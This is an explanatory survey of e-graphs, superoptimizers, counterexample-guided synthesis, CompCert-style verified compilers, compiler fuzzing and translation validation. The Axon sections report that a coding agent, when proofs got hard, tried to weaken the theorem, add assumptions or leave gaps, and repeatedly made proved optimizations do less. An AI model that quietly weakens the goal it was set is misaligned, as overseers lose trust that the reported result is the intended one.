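Sharing makes the e-graph compact. There are 17,643,225,600 ways to write the sum of ten different variables, counting every order and placement of brackets. An e-graph needs one group for each non-empty subset of the variables, or 1,023 groups with about 57,000 entries in total. But the number of entries roughly triples with each extra variable, so 40 variables would need about 10¹⁹ entries.

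The method also depends on its rules being correct. The second rule above is wrong for 32-bit integers that wrap around. If a is 2³⁰, a\*2 becomes −2³¹, and dividing by 2 gives −2³⁰. One such mistake merges two groups that aren't equal, and the error carries over to every expression built from them.

### Rules derived from a language's semantics

*Compiling by Proving* (Zhao, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2025) produces new rules automatically from a formal semantics. It uses K, a framework that generates an interpreter and verification tools from a programming language's definition, written as rewrite rules. One test case is the virtual machine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its ADD instruction requires five rule applications, which check the stack, charge a fee, add two numbers, store the sum and move to the next instruction.

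Zhao and colleagues first run the instruction symbolically, with unknown values in place of numbers, and record all possible paths in one graph. This graph is a proof that the instruction leads from its starting state to one of its final states. They then merge consecutive steps and move the branch conditions to the start, so that each path becomes a single rule. K tries the new rules first and uses the old ones when no new rule matches. The method resembles the first Futamura projection, with the semantics as the interpreter.

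It worked for 131 of the machine's 149 instructions. The failures included both jumps, all seven instructions for calling, creating or destroying contracts, and the arithmetic right shift. On average, the new rules cut the number of rewriting steps by 89.6%. The geometric mean speedup across 2,756 tests was 2.19 times, but four tests became slower. Symbolic execution of a Rust program that counts to 1,000 became 522 times faster, dropping from about 41 minutes to under 5 seconds. But the program has no input, so one rule can lead straight from its start to its end. All these comparisons are with K's original semantics, which applies its small rules one at a time, not with ordinary Ethereum software or compiled Rust.

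People still have to specify where each unit of code begins and ends, and how to recognize that two states belong to the same loop. The rules and their order then come from the semantics, so there is little left to choose. However, the method can only shorten the sequence of steps that the program already takes.

### Choosing the steps

Visser (2001), in *A Survey of Rewriting Strategies in Program Transformation Systems*, separates transformation rules from strategies, which are algorithms for choosing which rules to apply and in what order. Transformational programming was much more successful with rules than with strategies. Madden judges that finding the right sequence of folds and unfolds is almost as hard as constructing a formal proof of a program. Darlington admitted that his heuristics covered only a fairly small class of problems. Adding rules makes a system more general but also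 gives it more wrong sequences to choose from. If 20 rewrites are possible at each point, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps.

An optimizer can't just take whichever step helps most, either. According to *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, an intermediate version may be less efficient than the original and still lead to a more efficient program, and no general theory handles this satisfactorily. In the Fibonacci derivation, for example, right after step 1, computing fib(n+2) through fibtup(n) takes one more call than before, so an optimizer that accepted only immediate gains would reject that step.

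Correct rules make bad choices about which rewrites to apply much less dangerous. Martin Feather's system ZAP, an extension of Burstall and Darlington's, let users write plans to guide a derivation. Feather stressed that the plans were only advice and couldn't affect whether the final program was correct. A Gödel machine with a library of proven rewrites would have the same advantage. It could try them in any order without proving equivalence each time, though it would still have to find a sequence worth applying.

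Some improvements can't be reached by any sequence of rewrites. Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, proved that Burstall and Darlington's rules can reduce recursion depth by at most a constant factor. The Fibonacci example is consistent with this limit, since both programs go 30 calls deep and the saving comes entirely from removing repeated calls. A linear search through a million sorted items can go a million calls deep, while a binary search needs about 20. Zhu shows that the rules can't derive binary search from linear search, or merge sort from insertion sort. To find such programs, an optimizer needs larger building blocks, like the ready-made algorithm designs in KIDS, or it has to consider programs that its rules can't derive from the original and prove them equivalent afterwards.

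## How does a superoptimizer find shorter or faster code and prove it equivalent?

A superoptimizer searches for a better equivalent of a piece of code instead of applying a fixed list of improvements. A search procedure proposes candidates, a cost model estimates how small or fast each one is, and a check establishes whether a candidate is equivalent to the original. Because the check only compares the two programs, the search can propose any code, including code that no known rewrite rule would produce.

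*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) traces superoptimization to a 1979 program by Christopher Fraser that replaced pairs of neighbouring machine instructions with equivalent single ones. The name "superoptimizer" came in 1987, with a program that looked for much longer instruction sequences.

### A sign function in four instructions

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a short piece of machine code and searches for a shorter equivalent. It generates every one-instruction program from a chosen list of instructions, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until one computes the same function as the original. The only measure of a program is its number of instructions, so the first match is the shortest program that the list allows.

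One of Massalin's examples is the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. A C compiler turned it into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin thought most assembly programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a program with four instructions and no jumps.

The input x starts in register d0, and the result ends in register d1. The program relies on the carry, a one-bit flag. An addition sets the carry if the unsigned sum doesn't fit in 32 bits, and a subtraction sets it if it has to borrow.

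| Instruction | Effect | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 becomes d0 + d0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −6, carry 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 becomes 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 5, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

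Doubling x moves its sign bit into the carry, and the second instruction uses that bit to set d1 to 0 or −1, whatever d1 held before. The third instruction serves only to set the carry, since no later instruction uses the new value of d0.

An early version of the superoptimizer expressed the outputs of the original program and each candidate as Boolean formulas and compared them. It checked about 40 programs a second, enough to search sequences of up to three instructions. Massalin then ran each candidate on test inputs instead, which raised the rate to 50,000 a second. For the sign function, these inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin inspected by hand the programs that passed and had yet to find a wrong one.

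But a wrong program can pass these tests. Suppose we replace `negx` with `neg`, which computes 0 − d0, ignores the old carry and sets a new one if the result isn't zero. The program is now right for every input except −2³¹, the most negative 32-bit number. Doubling −2³¹ pushes out its only 1 bit and leaves d0 at zero, so `neg` clears the carry and the program returns −1 − 1 + 0 = −2. `negx` works because the carry is still 1 from the second instruction, so 0 − 0 − 1 borrows. The `neg` version would have passed all of Massalin's tests. A person inspecting it could easily miss the problem too, and Massalin's explanation of the correct program doesn't mention this input.

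### From instructions to a formula

An SMT solver can catch such an error once someone has described the instructions in logic. Each register becomes a bit-vector, which here is a row of 32 unknown bits. Each instruction becomes one or more equations that define new values in terms of old ones. For the four-instruction program, with every sum cut to 32 bits, the equations are:

- `add.l`: a = x + x, and c₁ is the top bit of x
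- `subx.l`: b = 0 − c₁, and c₂ = c₁
- `negx.l`: c₃ = 1 if a ≠ 0 or c₂ = 1, and otherwise c₃ = 0
- `addx.l`: r = b + b + c₃

Let s be 1 if x > 0, −1 if x < 0 and 0 if x = 0. The solver looks for an x that satisfies all these equations and r ≠ s. If it proves that none exists, the program is correct for all 4,294,967,296 inputs.

Here we can do the proof by hand. If x is negative, all three carries are 1 and b is −1, so r = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If x is positive, c₁, c₂ and b are 0. The doubled value a isn't 0, because 2x is less than 2³², so c₃ is 1 and r is 1. If x is 0, all of these values are 0, including r.

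A solver typically translates the equations into a formula about single bits. To add two numbers, it combines a bit from each with the carry from the position to the right. The result bit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Thirty-two copies of this rule describe a 32-bit addition. The solver then searches for bit values that make the whole formula true, and it can rule out huge groups of inputs at once.

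Memory is harder to describe, because two pointers may or may not refer to the same location. *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (Bansal and Aiken, 2006) handles this by adding conditions to the formula. For example, two reads from the same address must give the same data. Bansal and Aiken's tool covered nearly all of the more than 300 kinds of x86 instruction, and they wrote the formulas in about two weeks.

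### Learning from counterexamples

Solver queries are much slower than tests, so superoptimizers usually run tests first and send the solver only the candidates that pass. Bansal and Aiken, unlike Massalin, found 18 pairs that passed all the tests and then failed the exact check. This can happen if the code checks whether two computed values are equal. Random inputs almost never make them equal, so the tests cover only one of the two outcomes.

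Many later tools also add the solver's counterexamples to the tests. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and in its simplest form it repeats these steps:

1. The search proposes a candidate that gives the right output on every test input collected so far.
2. The solver looks for an input on which the candidate and the original differ.
3. If no such input exists, the candidate is equivalent and the loop ends.
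4. If the solver finds one, it becomes a new test input and the search continues.

Suppose that a search for the sign function starts with 5 as its only test. A program that always returns 1 passes, and the solver might give 0 as a counterexample. The next candidate returns the smaller of x and 1, which is right for 5 and 0, but the solver finds that it returns −3 for the input −3. The `neg` version then passes all three tests, and the solver has to respond with −2³¹, the only input for which that version is wrong. The `negx` version passes all four tests, and the solver proves it equivalent.

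Each new test also eliminates every other candidate that fails it, without another query. The four inputs in this example are a better test set than Massalin's 2,049 consecutive numbers because they include the one that exposes the incorrect candidate.

### Where the candidates come from

Massalin's program ran a separate search for each function. Bansal and Aiken wanted to optimize ordinary compiled programs, so they searched for replacements for thousands of fragments at once. They collected short instruction sequences from existing programs, ran each on two random machine states, and stored the sequences in a table indexed by the results. Their tool then generated all x86 sequences of up to three instructions and looked up each one's results in the table. If it found a match, it ran the 18 tests and then the exact check.

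They treated sequences as the same if they differed only in the names of registers or constants, and left out any instruction that a more efficient one could replace. This cut the number of three-instruction sequences from 162.1 billion to 3.11 billion. At their rate of 500,000 sequences a second, the search takes under two hours instead of nearly four days.

On small loops that process arrays, the discovered rewrites made code 1.7 to 10 times as fast as GCC's output. Some of the largest gains came from x86 instructions that process several numbers at once, which GCC didn't seem to use at the time. The speedup on complete programs from SPEC, a standard set of benchmarks, was only 1–5% and varied between runs. It was less than 1% when compared with Intel's compiler.

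Denali, which Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall developed at Compaq in 2001, starts from a set of equality rules. It uses a single structure to represent all the programs that the rules can reach, as equality saturation later did, and searches it for the fastest one. If the rules are correct, the result is too, but Denali can't find a program that its rules don't reach. Bansal and Aiken describe both Denali and Massalin's program as aids for experts who want to speed up an occasional critical loop, since optimizing one fragment could take many hours.

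STOKE, a superoptimizer for 64-bit x86 code published in 2013, makes small random changes to a program and scores each result on how wrong its outputs are on the tests and how long it is likely to take to run. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, so the search can pass through incorrect programs on its way to a better correct one. An exact check then decides whether the final program is equivalent to the original. This kind of search can't guarantee the shortest program, but it can handle longer ones. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that STOKE can handle memory and floating-point instructions, and also loops when combined with another tool.

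Sasnauskas and colleagues' tool, Souper, uses the solver for most of the search. It works on LLVM's intermediate language, starting from one value and tracing back everything that value depends on, rather than taking neighbouring instructions. It then gives the solver a collection of instructions to connect so that they produce the right output for some input. A second query checks the resulting program on all inputs, and if it fails, Souper rules out that arrangement and tries again. Souper first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, such as a constant, then for one that needs a single instruction, and so on.

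Souper also gives the solver facts that the program has already established at that point. Suppose the code checks whether a equals x and differs from y. Both comparisons are necessary in general, but if an earlier branch has established that x < y, then a can't equal both x and y, so Souper can drop the second comparison.

### What Souper gained

Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, which reduced Clang's size by 4.4%, from 67.2 to 64.3 megabytes. Much of the saving seems to come from assertions, checks that programmers add to catch mistakes while a program runs. Souper proved that many of them could never fail, so LLVM could delete them. When Clang was built without assertions, Souper saved only about 0.6 megabytes.

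The smaller Clang was also about 2% slower. Souper had only replaced computed values with constants, which should almost always help, and Sasnauskas and colleagues couldn't explain the slowdown. Among the SPEC programs, five became faster and seven became slower. Some also grew, because the replacements changed where LLVM copied functions into their callers. Souper's cost model, which mostly counts instructions, can't predict such side effects.

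Compiler developers also used Souper to find optimizations they could add themselves. Microsoft's developers ran it on 15,846 different fragments from the Windows kernel and other Windows components, with a one-minute limit per fragment, and it found more efficient versions of 935. For example, (x | 5) & 4 is always 4, because the first operation sets the only bit that the second one keeps. Microsoft's compiler could already make many of these 935 improvements. The developers wrote 40 of the others as general rules, checked the rules with a separate tool and added them to the compiler. This made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

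Decades of manual work on LLVM and Microsoft's compiler had left little for Souper to find. *EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with a less thoroughly optimized language, the bytecode of small programs that users can load into the Linux kernel, often to handle network traffic. The paper reports that its superoptimizer discovered 795 rewrite rules and made programs 24.37% smaller on average than Clang's output. For some network programs, running time fell by an average of 6.6%.

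Linux has its own safety checker for these programs, which rejects any that are too long or that it can't show to be safe. A rewrite can be equivalent to the original and still fail this check, so EPSO applies the kernel's safety constraints to each candidate before it uses the solver to check equivalence. The slow search happens once, in advance, and produces rules that can be matched quickly against new programs. Bansal and Aiken had already found that such rules carry over well to other programs, since a database built from the SPEC programs alone captured 97% of the optimizations available in the Firefox browser.

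### Turning one rewrite into a general rule

A superoptimizer's discoveries are often too specific to be useful elsewhere. For example, it might find this replacement, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ:

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 = (x & 94) ⊕ 53

This rule is useful only in programs that contain exactly these numbers. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, use this example to explain how to generalize a rewrite. The general form replaces the numbers with unknown constants and adds a precondition:

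((x ⊕ C₁) & C₂) ⊕ C₃ = (x & C₂) ⊕ C₄, provided that C₄ = (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃

The rule is correct because (x ⊕ C₁) & C₂ equals (x & C₂) ⊕ (C₁ & C₂). In the original, 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. The general rule works for any C₁, C₂ and C₃, and a compiler can calculate C₄ in advance.

Finding the right precondition can be difficult. In one bug report, an LLVM maintainer wrote, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues built LPG, a system that uses a language model to propose general forms. The model replaces constants with symbols, replaces parts of expressions with unknown values, weakens preconditions, and extends the rule to other bit widths. Alive2, an automatic checker for LLVM code, uses a solver to test whether the replacement refines the original. A separate tool estimates whether the replacement is worthwhile. If a proposal fails, the model gets the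 feedback and tries again.

LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites, including 74 of the 81 that involved only integers. Hydra, an earlier tool that searches systematically for general forms, generalized 35 of those 81. The language model's training data might have included some of the answers, so Liao and colleagues also collected 62 rewrites reported after the models' knowledge cutoff dates, and LPG generalized 54 of them. It also produced a general rule for the rewrite that the maintainer had been unable to generalize, and the maintainer agreed that the rule was correct.

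The model's proposals don't have to be correct, because Alive2 rejects those it finds to be wrong. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning in a similarly safe place, between Souper's search and its solver. It trains a small neural network to predict which candidates would fail the equivalence check, so that Souper can discard them without querying the solver. A bad prediction can make Souper miss a good optimization but can't make it accept a wrong one, because the solver still checks every remaining candidate. The network and an older method of discarding candidates together cut compilation time by 51% compared with using neither. Most of this came from the older method, and adding the network saved only 12% compared with using the older method alone.

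### Why the fragments stay short

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), the manual for a small superoptimizer called Aha!, reports that a three-instruction search took 0.33 seconds and a four-instruction search took 101 seconds, about 306 times as long. It estimates that a five-instruction search would take about 350 times as long as a four-instruction one, or roughly 10 hours. The factor grows because each added instruction gives the next one another register to choose from. Even if the factor stayed at 350, a six-instruction search would take nearly five months and a seven-instruction search about 137 years.

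Massalin's search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours, but only by severely limiting the choices at each position. At 50,000 programs a second, a search can test 900 million programs in five hours, which allows only five or six choices at each of the 12 positions. Massalin's longest result, an 18-instruction program that converts eight-digit decimal numbers to binary, came from three separate searches.

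Better pruning shrinks the search but doesn't remove its exponential growth. EPSO, for example, counts how many registers and memory regions still have the wrong value. Each needs at least one instruction, so if three are wrong and only two instructions remain, EPSO abandons that branch. Solver-based search avoids trying every program, but Sasnauskas and colleagues say that in the worst case it is no better than a naive search. Souper ignores fragments above a certain size because very large queries perform badly. The solver often times out even on the queries it does receive, and Souper then has to keep the original code.

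Loops are a further obstacle because they don't translate into a fixed number of equations. Bansal and Aiken illustrate this with a loop that doubles every number in a linked list. Starting from unoptimized code, their tool made all but one of the improvements that a standard compiler makes. It still copied the current position in the list to memory and back on every pass, because it didn't detect that the next pass would need the same value.

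Even for a short fragment, the proof relies on the solver and the description of the language being correct. Sasnauskas and colleagues once traced a misbehaving program to a wrong answer from Z3, a widely used solver. In another experiment, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed after Souper optimized LLVM and Clang. In every failure they inspected, the compiler's own code had executed undefined behaviour. They suspected that Souper had merely exposed these mistakes, but they hadn't ruled out a defect in Souper. They propose using a solver that outputs a proof of each equivalence and adding those proofs to CompCert's, so that the theorem covering the rest of the compiler would also cover automatically discovered rewrites.

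## How can a whole compiler be proved correct in advance?

A compiler's developers can prove one theorem that covers every program it compiles, whereas a superoptimizer has to query its solver again for each new piece of code. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification": the compiled code should behave as the source program's semantics prescribes. *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* proposes compilers as a challenge problem for the same reason. A self-improving system with a verified compiler could recompile any of its own code without a new proof.

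The first proof that a compiler was correct, published in 1967, covered a compiler for arithmetic expressions, and researchers checked such a proof by machine in 1972. CompCert extended the idea to a large subset of C. Its 2009 version ran 14 passes in sequence, each of which translated or optimized the whole program.

### CompCert's theorem

Leroy states the theorem for all source programs S, compiled programs C and behaviours B that aren't in the set Wrong:

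if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

Here S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B. The compiler, Comp, returns either OK(C) or an error. Wrong contains the behaviours of programs that go wrong by attempting an operation that the semantics does not define, such as reading past the end of an array.

The theorem doesn't apply if the compiler reports an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy treats whether CompCert accepts useful programs as a question for testing.

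The theorem also doesn't apply to source programs that go wrong. If a program reads the eleventh element of a ten-element array, the compiled code may crash or continue with whatever value is in memory there. To use the theorem, programmers have to prove separately that their source program never goes wrong. If they also prove that the source program's behaviour meets a specification, the compiled code meets it too.

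CompCert defines some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, which rules out some optimizations. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that GCC and LLVM evaluate (x+1)>x to 1, which C permits because signed overflow is undefined. In CompCert's semantics, signed overflow wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest integer gives the smallest one. The comparison then gives 0, and the same optimization would be wrong.

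CompCert's theorem goes from source to compiled code, the opposite direction to refinement. The two are equivalent here because Leroy assumes that both languages are deterministic. The compiled program has only one behaviour for given inputs, so if it has the source program's behaviour, it can't have another. The source-to-compiled direction is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program one step at a time.

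### A simulation on three lines of code

Constant propagation replaces variables with their values when the compiler can work them out in advance. In this example, x is an input:

| Line | Source | After constant propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 4` | `a = 4` |
| 2 | `b = a * 3` | `b = 12` |
| 3 | `print(b + x)` | `print(12 + x)` |

The compiler first lists the known variable values just before each line. The list is empty before line 1, contains a = 4 before line 2, and contains a = 4 and b = 12 before line 3.

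To prove that both programs print the same number, we define a relation between their states. A state consists of the next line to run and the current values of the variables. A source state s is related to a compiled state t, written s ~ t, if:

- both programs are about to run the same line;
- every variable has the same value in both;
- those values agree with the compiler's list for that line.

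We then show that each step preserves the relation. If s ~ t and the source program moves from s to s′, the compiled program must be able to move from t to some t′ with the same inputs and outputs, such that s′ ~ t′. Proof engineers draw this as a square, called a simulation diagram:

```
 s  --- ~ ---  t
 |             |
 v             v
 s' --- ~ ---  t'
```

The square holds for all three lines:

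1. Both programs set a to 4, which agrees with the list for line 2.
2. The source program computes a\*3. The relation guarantees that a is 4, so it stores 12, as the compiled program does.
3. The source program prints b+x. The relation guarantees that b is 12, so both programs print 12+x.

The programs start at line 1 with the same values, so their first states are related. By induction, all later states are too, whatever x is.

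Without the third condition, the relation would include a pair of states at line 2 where a is 5 in both programs. From those states, the source would store 15 and the compiled program would store 12. No real run reaches them, but the proof has to exclude them.

CompCert's proof covers every program, so it goes through each kind of instruction instead of particular lines. For each kind, it shows that the square holds whenever the compiler's lists are consistent. Where two branches meet, for example, a consistent list contains only facts that hold on both.

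After constant propagation, nothing reads a or b, so another pass could delete the first two lines and leave `print(12 + x)`. Since a and b no longer exist in the new program, the relation for this pass only requires live variables to match, meaning those the rest of the program may still read. Leroy uses the same idea for register allocation, which assigns variables to the processor's few registers. Requiring every variable to match its register at all times would prevent two variables from sharing a register, even if the program had finished with the first before it needed the second.

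Deleting a line also means that the source program takes a step while the compiled program takes none. The proof has to show that this can't continue forever, because otherwise a source program that runs forever could correspond to a compiled program that has stopped. A count that falls with each unmatched step, like the one behind Sands's improvement theorem, can rule this out.

The proofs of separate passes combine easily. Suppose one pass turns S into I and another turns I into C. If S has a behaviour B that isn't in Wrong, the first proof shows that I has it, and the second shows that C has it too. Each pass can therefore use its own relation, but every intermediate language needs a formal semantics. CompCert had eight intermediate languages in 2009, many of them only slightly different from each other, because small translations were easier to prove correct.

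### The cost of the proof and the speed of the code

The 2009 version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of these lines, the semantics 10% and the proofs 76%, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler code. According to Hasp Project, it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years of work by 2018.

Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code. It was 7% slower on average than GCC's code at optimization level `-O1` and 12% slower than at `-O2`. Standard benchmarks used parts of C that CompCert didn't support, so Leroy assembled a set of test programs, including encryption, data compression and a ray tracer. He warned that the set was too small for firm conclusions.

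### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If the executables from two compilers gave the same output and the one from a third didn't, the third compiler probably had a bug.

This works only if each test program has a single meaning. The C standard of 1999 describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may choose between several outcomes. Csmith avoids some of these by never generating the code that causes them, such as infinite recursion. It also analyses pointers as it writes each program and discards any fragment that fails its safety checks. It adds runtime checks to arithmetic that might overflow. Each program ends by printing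 a checksum of its global variables, so an error anywhere in the calculation is likely to change the output.

The tests found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. The middle end, which carries out most of the general optimizations, contained 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs.

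CompCert also produced wrong code, but the errors came from parts the proof didn't cover. CompCert 1.6 returned 0 for the C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always 1, because it compared the numbers as unsigned, converting −1 to 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which prepared C code for the proved passes. Leroy later extended the proof to cover such conversions. In other tests, CompCert generated PowerPC instructions with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule this out because CompCert's formal description of the processor left out the limit.

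Yang and colleagues write of CompCert that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent." By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the proof excluded the kinds of mistakes common in GCC and LLVM. But their test generator, Csmith, didn't produce programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

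### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Leroy listed four parts of the trusted base in 2009:

- the formal semantics of the C subset and of PowerPC assembly language;
- the unproved parts of the compiler: the parser and related C processing, the assembler and the linker;
- the tools that turn the Coq code into a program that runs, namely Coq's translator to the language OCaml and the OCaml compiler;
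- Coq itself, which Leroy considered the least worrying.

He considered the semantics the most delicate part, since no proof can establish that it matches what programmers and processors do. CompCert's semantics, for instance, models memory as an unlimited collection of blocks. A real program can run out of stack space, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Later additions to CompCert introduced new errors, though these did not always produce wrong code. In a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had evidently worked on the compiler recalls adding 64-bit integers on machines with smaller registers. This created new cases everywhere from the semantics to the register allocator, and Csmith found several that the developers had missed. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which the theorem allows.

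CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the functional language ML, has a smaller trusted base than CompCert. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues introduced it in 2014. Its proof covers the parser and extends to the bytes of machine code, so users don't have to trust an assembler. Compiled programs also include a verified garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. The theorem allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which makes it weaker in form than CompCert's but closer to what happens on a real machine. CakeML can also compile itself.

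### One proof for each optimization

In 2009 CompCert's optimizations included constant propagation and the removal of some repeated calculations. Researchers have since proved stronger ones correct, usually one or two per paper. In 2009 Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy did this for lazy code motion, which moves calculations to avoid repeating them. In 2021 David Monniaux and Cyril Six published a proved optimization that moves calculations out of loops when their results never change. In 2022 Six and colleagues published a proved scheduler that reorders instructions across branches so that the processor waits less.

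Some of these proofs are hard because the optimization rearranges the whole program. The reply to Regehr explains that inlining, which copies a function's body into its callers, took work to prove correct because changes to a program's control flow are "painful to formalize". But once the developers found the right invariant, it covered all cases.

Ye and colleagues point out that a verified compiler can use only passes that have been proved correct, much as an optimizer like egg can use only its rewrite rules. A self-improving system could keep adding passes, but each would need a new proof, which until recently took months of expert work.

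### Compilers written and proved by agents

Coding agents can now do much of this work. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for a small language inspired by Fortran. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code and proofs in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The project has 38,188 lines, about 31,000 of them theorems and proofs.

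That is close to the size of the first CompCert, but Axon's language is far simpler, with no procedures and only one-dimensional arrays. Rinard thinks earlier verified compilers were almost certainly in the model's training data. On average, Axon's code took 2.18 times as long to run as code from GNU's Fortran compiler at `-O2`, although Axon checks array bounds and the Fortran code doesn't.

Axon's theorems resemble CompCert's but also require the compiler to produce code for every well-formed program. Axon's basic translation is proved correct in advance. A checker, also proved correct, examines the result of each optimization and discards that result if the check fails.

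Rinard didn't read the proved code. The proof attempts exposed several mistakes, including a case in which copying a floating-point variable generated no code. But when proofs became difficult, the agent often tried to weaken the theorem, add assumptions or leave gaps. Someone therefore has to check that the final theorem is still the intended one. Rinard scanned the roughly 1,900 lines of semantics and other unproved parts and found them plausible, but didn't audit them rigorously.

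At least two errors involved those assumptions. A test revealed that Axon's register allocator used a register that macOS reserves. The proof could easily have missed this, because Axon's model describes the processor but not the operating system. The model also rounds twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, while the real instruction rounds once, so the last digits of a result can differ from those in the proof.

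*Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, introduced a more practical compiler, Solidus, in July 2026. Solidus translates Yul into code for the Ethereum virtual machine. Yul is an intermediate language used by the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) cites a similar verified compiler that Powdr had announced three weeks earlier.

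Agents worked on Solidus for more than 1,700 hours, which cost about $150,000, and no human wrote or read any of the code. People still decided which changes to the specification were acceptable. The agents also needed human help with the central proof. They had spent days trying to prove equivalence for every possible state of the other contracts a program might call. Paradigm's researchers suggested a stronger theorem that was easier to prove: the programs are equivalent however the outside world works, as long as the same call gets the same response.

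The proof relies on a modified version of the semantics described in Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026). Nethermind tested the original version against Ethereum's official test suite. The proof starts from Yul because Solidity has no accepted formal semantics. Solidus rejects programs with unbounded recursion because its theorem rules out stack overflow, as Paradigm's *How it works* explains, and no proof can guarantee enough stack space if the recursion depth depends on the input. Paradigm calls the project pre-alpha and warns that contestants might exploit gaps in the verification.

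At its launch, Solidus produced almost three times as much code as the standard Solidity compiler. Paradigm opened a contest to improve it, in which entrants could rewrite any pass and its proof but couldn't change the main theorem or the semantics. The theorem doesn't cover gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, so the organizers measured it on a private set of contracts. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that gas use fell from 90.7 million to 60.8 million (33%) between 22 and 30 July, and that the theorem was proved again for each of the 13 record-setting entries. These gains started from an inefficient compiler, but they show that a compiler can change quickly while the theorem it must satisfy stays fixed.

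Proofs still take a lot of work, even for agents. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code implement three optimizations for Axon twice, once with a proof in advance and once with a check of each result. For constant propagation, the proved version took 9 hours and 40 minutes of active work and 6,131 new lines of proof. The checked version took 1 hour and 10 minutes and needed no new proof for the optimization itself, though the shared checker needed some updates.

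The agent also repeatedly tried to make the proved optimizations do less, and chose slower algorithms because they were easier to reason about. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, proved constant propagation took 4.1 seconds. The unproved version took 0.03 seconds, plus 0.4 seconds to check its result.

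## How can the output of an untrusted optimizer be checked each time it runs?

Translation validation checks an optimizer's output after every run, as one half of Rinard's experiment did. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced it in 1998, and George Necula applied it to GCC in 2000. The checker tries to prove that the optimized code is equivalent to the original or refines it. The optimizer itself doesn't have to be proved correct, so it can be millions of lines of C++ or a language model.

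### A loop without its multiplication

Compilers often replace a multiplication inside a loop with a cheaper addition:

```
old                        new
i = 0                      i = 0
                           t = 0
while i < n:               while i < n:
    print(i * 12)              print(t)
    i = i + 1                  t = t + 12
                               i = i + 1
```

Suppose for now that all arithmetic wraps around at 32 bits. A validator can prove the two programs equivalent in four steps:

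1. It matches points in the old program with points in the new one. Here these are the start, the top of the loop and the end. Every loop needs a matched point, so that the code between points contains no loops.
2. It guesses how the variables are related at each point. At the top of the loop, i and n have the same values in both programs, and t = 12·i.
3. It generates a condition for each stretch of code between matched points. If the relation holds at the beginning of the stretch, both programs must follow corresponding paths, print the same things and end up in states where the next relation holds.
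4. It discharges the conditions, usually by passing them to a solver.

In the example, i and t are both 0 when the loop starts, so t = 12·i. On each pass, the old program prints 12·i and the new one prints t, which is the same number. Then t grows by 12 and i by 1, and 12·i + 12 = 12·(i+1), so t = 12·i still holds. Both programs leave the loop at the same time because i and n have the same values in both. By induction, the programs print the same numbers for every n.

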